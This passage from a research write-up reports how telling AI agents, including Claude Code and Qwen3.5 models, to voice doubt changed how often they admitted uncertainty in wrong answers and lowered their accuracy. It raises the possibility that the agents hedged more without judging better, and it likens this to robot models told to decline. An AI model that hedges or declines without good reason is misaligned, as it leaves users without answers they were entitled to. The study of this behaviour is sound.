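In three of the four agents, admissions rose steeply, so the underlying models could express doubt but had not been given a reason to. Accuracy fell in all four, and extra refusals cannot explain the loss because the agents still had to answer every question. Perhaps considering alternatives led them to abandon some right answers. The instruction had little effect on Claude Code on BrowseComp, where its admission rate rose only from 0 to 3.9%.

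The researchers counted admissions only in wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the agents also became more doubtful about right ones. If they did, the instruction made them hedge more without improving their judgement, as happened when Wu and colleagues instructed household-robot models to decline.

The study includes only one comparison of model sizes within a family. With the usual prompt and the same harness, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 admitted uncertainty in 49% of its wrong answers to questions with contradictory passages, compared with 35% for the 9-billion-parameter version. Each model's questions were chosen based on its own beliefs, so part of the gap may come from the questions.
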